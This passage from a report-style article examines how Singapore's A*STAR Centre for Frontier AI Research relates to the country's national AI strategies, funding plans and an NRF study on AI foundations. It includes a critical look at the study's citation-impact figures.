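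Sustainability no longer appears in any of the four current pillars, although A*STAR said in March 2022 that reducing AI's carbon emissions was one reason for founding the centre. Some of the related research continues for other reasons. The advertisement for the value alignment post also includes work on adapting language models with fewer resources, partly so that they can run on personal devices. Neural networks that incorporate physical laws could still reduce the computing power that simulations need.

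## The centre and Singapore's national AI plans

CFAR's research themes resemble several priorities in Singapore's national AI plans, and some people worked on both. However, no public document shows that the government founded the centre to carry out those plans, and the main plan at the time was about putting AI to use.

### The plans in force in 2021

In Singapore's first national AI strategy, Smart Nation Singapore's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019), the government aimed for the country to become "a leader in developing and deploying scalable, impactful AI solutions" by 2030. It began with five national projects, on freight planning, municipal services, chronic disease, personalised education and border clearance. The stated objective of research, as well as of regulation and training, was effective deployment. The government argued that the technology was often ready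 and that redesigning processes, systems and rules around it was harder.

The government gave fundamental research less emphasis. It described a balanced portfolio of fundamental research, research that helps AI spread (such as explainable AI and "data-lite" AI), and applied research for nine key sectors. It had already committed more than S$500 million to AI under RIE2020, the funding plan before RIE2025, but did not say how much went to each kind of research. It also planned to spend S$200 million over five years on faster supercomputers and networks.

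RIE2025, which began in 2021, covered all fields of research. The International Science Council's *Singapore AI* (2026) puts the plan's budget at S$25 billion and describes AI as a central pillar. The emphasis was again practical. *Singapore's AI Ecosystem* (2026), a guide from the Dutch enterprise agency RVO, mentions support for explainable AI, methods for small datasets and federated learning, and an aim to bring research to market faster.

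The NRF launched a third initiative, the national programme AI Singapore, in 2017. Its partners included the agencies for economic development and for infocomm and media, according to *AI.SG* (2017), an online announcement by the digital ministry, MDDI. The programme trains engineers and helps companies adopt AI. By 2019 it had taken on more than 38 company projects, ten of which had put AI into production. It also funds basic research through open competitions, on subjects such as continual learning, privacy and resource-efficient AI. AI Singapore describes its work as "use-inspired research", almost the same phrase that A*STAR chose for CFAR.

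### What a fundamental centre could add

Researchers in Singapore could therefore get public money for basic AI research before CFAR existed. But a grant pays for one project for a limited time, while a centre can keep a group working on the same problem for much longer. This was probably CFAR's main addition to the national effort, although A*STAR does not appear to have explained the founding this way.

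A strategy focused on deploying AI also requires fundamental research. The national project on chronic disease, for example, would need models that can handle distribution shift, the subject of CFAR's second pillar.

The research need not happen in Singapore, which is a problem for this argument. The government wrote that the country could not lead on every front and had to choose where to build its own capabilities and where to "tap on" advances made elsewhere. Most AI research is available to anyone who can understand it. A small country that funds its own fundamental research needs either a subject that richer laboratories neglect or a reason to want the researchers themselves.

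### The New Foundations of AI study

Ong, CFAR's adviser, led a study that offered both. The National Research Foundation's *A Foundational Research Capabilities Report on New Foundations of AI* (2023) took from August 2021 to January 2023 to prepare, as one of a series under RIE2025 on areas of science that deserved investment. It had four aims:

- to compare Singapore's AI research with the rest of the world's and find possible "peaks of excellence"
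- to identify long-term foundations of AI worth funding
- to review the technologies that could build those foundations
- to suggest research topics and applications, with their likely effects on a sustainable economy

The phrase "peak of excellence" also appears, unexplained, in CFAR's mission. Ong's team used it alongside citation figures, so it probably means a subject in which Singaporean research is among the world's most influential.

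The core team had eight researchers from four universities and A*STAR, including Cheston Tan, who represented CFAR. More than 30 other people contributed, including Tsang, Joey Zhou and Wang Zhaoxia from CFAR, and specialists in law, philosophy and psychology. The team held workshops with industry leaders, agency heads and the public, and asked reviewers abroad for comments. The NRF commissioned the work but attached a notice that the contents might not represent its opinions.

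The team proposed four foundations. Each has some counterpart in CFAR's first pillars:

| Foundation | Meaning | Closest CFAR pillar in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | AI that follows human values, with people responsible for how they deploy it | Resilient and Safe AI |
| Sustainable AI | Progress that depends less on ever more data and computing power | Sustainable AI |
| Rationalizable AI | AI whose reasoning, causes and effects people can understand | Parts of Resilient and Safe AI and of AGI |
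| Synergistic AI | AI components that work together in machines, and people and machines that complement each other | Part of AGI |

The match is closest on sustainability, which Ong's team, like A*STAR, divided into the "sustainability of AI" and "AI for sustainability". On safety, the team and CFAR used similar terms but defined them differently. CFAR called a model safe if it stayed accurate when data shifted, and resilient if it recovered after failing. The team used "safe" for protecting privacy and data, and "resilient" for staying accurate under attack, which CFAR would have called safe. Responsible AI also included fairness and alignment with human values, neither of which was in CFAR's definition.

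An example from medicine shows why the team wanted rationalizable AI. A system trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them to intensive care, where they received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care would have denied it to patients who had been surviving because of it. Doctors who could see the rule would have recognised the mistake. CFAR divided this kind of work between two pillars, with explainable AI under safety and causal reasoning under AGI.

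AGI had no foundation of its own. Ong's team called it the "Holy Grail" of AI research and discussed it mainly in connection with neuroscience, whereas CFAR made it a pillar.

### The case for cheaper and more explainable models

Ong's team started from the trend towards larger models, which need data and computing power that only the richest organisations can afford. People also struggle to understand how these models reach their answers. For the short term, the team advised Singapore to invest heavily in computing, so that researchers who wanted to run large experiments would come and stay. For the long term, it favoured fundamental research on models that need far less computing and are also safe, resilient and explainable. It considered sustainable AI a young field in which an early start could make Singapore a world leader.

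This is a reasonable plan for a country that can't outspend Google. Its weak point is the assumption that richer laboratories would neglect efficiency. They pay for the computing, so they have a strong motive to reduce it. In its 2026 strategy update, the Singapore Government observed that the cost of deploying AI had "fallen dramatically" since 2023, while companies built most of the leading models. Efficient AI is no longer a neglected subject, but it may still be worth studying in Singapore, where energy and land are scarce.

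The team's view of language models also soon became outdated. The team described systems that drifted into illogical statements after a few paragraphs and reasoned inconsistently, while the government's update describes agents that plan and carry out tasks with growing autonomy.

### Singapore's citation record

The study's most striking figures are for field-weighted citation impact (FWCI), which divides the citations a set of publications received by the number expected from the average for their field. A score of 1 is the world average. If papers in a field average 10 citations, a set that averages 20 has an FWCI of 2. The adjustment matters because researchers cite one another far more often in some fields than in others.

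Singapore ranked first among the countries and regions that Ong's team compared for 2018 to 2021. These are five of the 15:

| Country or region | FWCI | AI publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3.51 | 3,767 | 78,851 |
| Hong Kong | 3.39 | 3,375 | 69,287 |
| Switzerland | 3.12 | 2,915 | 53,777 |
| United States | 2.89 | 50,816 | 818,841 |
| China | 1.84 | 85,996 | 892,675 |

The average Singaporean paper did better than the average American one. But the United States published more than 13 times as many papers and received more than ten times as many citations, so it had far more influence overall. Singapore ranked first in the subject group that included language processing and recommender systems, at 3.85, but fifth in the group that included computer vision.

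A few heavily cited papers can raise an average substantially. If 99 papers each receive exactly the expected number of citations and one receives 252 times that number, the FWCI of all 100 is 3.51. Singapore's total is too large for one paper to explain, but a modest number of highly cited ones could account for much of its lead. The measure also does not show whether anyone used the research, and it leaves out work that companies kept private. A paper with authors in Singapore and the United States can raise the scores of both countries. Ong's team recognised part of the problem and recommended indicators that go beyond publications to the effects of AI in the real world.

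Some of the study's other comparisons are weaker. The team noted that six of the 20 people on two IEEE lists worked in Singapore, and called this "30% of all the top AI researchers in the world", but each list covers just ten promising young researchers. The team also counted 103 articles about responsible AI from Singapore since 2018. It was the main topic of nine of them, compared with 70 of 150 articles worldwide. Singapore can hardly have produced two-thirds of the world's articles, so the two counts probably came from different kinds of search. They are poor support for the conclusion that Singapore was neglecting the subject, though that conclusion may be right.

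CFAR can take little credit for the citation record, because nearly all of the period it covers came before the centre had a director. But the figures show that Singapore already had strong AI researchers for a new centre to draw on.

### Did the national strategy lead to CFAR?

CFAR's documented ties to the national plans are limited. CFAR's people helped write the NRF study. Its researchers also won NRF fellowships and AI Singapore grants, but these went to individual projects in open competition and are not evidence that either body funded the centre. A*STAR's chairman in 2022 was also the permanent secretary responsible for national research, so the two sides could easily have coordinated, but no public record shows what part, if any, she played in setting up CFAR.

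The study describes CFAR as a "key R&D initiative", the closest the centre came to national recognition in its early years. The endorsement is weak because CFAR's own adviser, Ong, led the study team. The same passage says that two IEEE Fellows, presumably Tsang and Ong, led the centre. If so, Ong's team saw his role as more than advisory, which fits A*STAR's later statement that he was instrumental in establishing CFAR.

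The study cannot by itself explain why A*STAR founded the centre. Work on it began in August 2021, at about the time A*STAR formed CFAR, and ended a month after the official opening. A*STAR had named all three pillars by March 2022, when the study still had most of a year to run. In the final version, Ong's team treated CFAR as an existing body and suggested new institutes for sustainable, responsible and rationalizable AI. Early workshops could have influenced the pillars, but if A*STAR had taken its safety pillar from the study, it would probably have taken the definitions too.

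Ong himself is a more likely common source. In an interview printed in the 2019 strategy, about two years before either project began, he listed five "cornerstones" of AI research for society: rationalisability, resilience, reproducibility, realism and responsibility. Two of these became foundations in the study, and resilience appears in the name of a CFAR pillar. He also said he was interested in how AI could contribute to sustainability.

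The 2019 strategy gave A*STAR a general reason to do more fundamental research, but the strategy's plans for government research investment do not include a new centre. No ministerial speech or budget statement appears to name CFAR as a means of carrying out the strategy. The centre probably began as A*STAR's own project, designed by people who had helped to shape the national priorities.

The study more clearly influenced what came afterwards. The Civil Service College's *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore*, an article in the civil service's journal, calls it a key reference for national research priorities, which the article lists as responsible, resource-efficient and reasoning AI. These correspond roughly to three of the four foundations.

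### The 2023 strategy and Tsang's national work

In December 2023 the government replaced its first strategy with National AI Strategy 2.0, whose vision is "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World". The new strategy has ten "enablers", from talent to computing power. Research became a separate enabler, equal in standing to industry and government. In the 2019 strategy, research had been part of a partnership meant largely to get AI into use. The government also promised to update its plans for AI research so that Singapore could keep its lead in selected areas.

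CFAR's strongest tie to a national programme is through its director, Tsang, who according to A*STAR has led the national initiative on trustworthy foundation models since 2024. Foundation models are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The initiative is part of the National Multimodal LLM Programme, which develops models for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore built the programme's SEA-LION text models, and A*STAR built MERaLiON, which is designed to understand regional accents, dialects and emotional cues in speech. By mid-2026 SEA-LION had more than 60 deployments. Tsang was a natural choice to lead the initiative because trustworthiness is close to CFAR's original work on safety. His appointment came more than a year after the centre opened, so it can't explain why A*STAR founded it.

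A*STAR also credits Tsang with overseeing AI Singapore's Materials Design Grand Challenge, which probably means that he leads one project within it, on alloys and composites. AI Singapore's *S$20M research funding to address challenges* describes what seems to be the same competition and another on robust AI. The two competitions drew 16 proposals, nine of them on materials, and an evaluation committee chose five for the first stage of funding.

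### The S$1 billion plan

Public funding for fundamental AI research has since grown. Tan, A*STAR's chairman, put the RIE2030 budget at S$37 billion, 32 per cent more than in the previous five years, which implies that the RIE2025 budget had grown from its original S$25 billion to about S$28 billion. He also said that Singapore would establish three centres of excellence for basic AI research.

Details followed on 24 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) commits more than S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030, divided among fundamental research, applied research and talent. Malay Mail (2026) compares this with the more than S$500 million that Singapore invested from 2019 to 2023. The new research centres will work on responsible AI, resource-efficient AI, emerging methods and general-purpose AI.

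Teo (2026), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*, gave a local reason for the interest in efficiency. Singapore wants to allow up to 50 per cent more data centre capacity while reaching net-zero emissions by 2050. Teo, the digital minister, compared the task to the country's water shortage, which led to decades of research on recycling wastewater and eventually to technology that Singaporean companies sold abroad. She wanted the centres to pursue "long-term, difficult questions" and share their discoveries openly. These centres are separate from the more than 60 that companies have set up in Singapore to apply AI, and will be fewer in number, according to The Star's *Singapore to invest RM3.3bil over five years to boost AI public research* (2026).

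The priorities closely match CFAR's three original pillars. By 2026, however, CFAR no longer listed sustainability, just as the government was making resource-efficient AI a national priority. CFAR's optimisation pillar may partly cover this subject. The centre's shift towards agents fits the plan better, since the government's mid-2026 update adds agentic AI to the subjects for the new centres.

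CFAR has no documented part in the planned centres. Neither the ministry's announcement nor Teo's speech mentions it, although Teo praised A*STAR's work on manufacturing and language models. In the mid-2026 update, the government still said only that it would establish the centres, and named no hosts. Public research institutions will host them, so A*STAR could host one, and CFAR's subjects would make it an obvious candidate within the agency. It would face strong competition from the universities, which Teo singled out for their papers at the major AI conferences.
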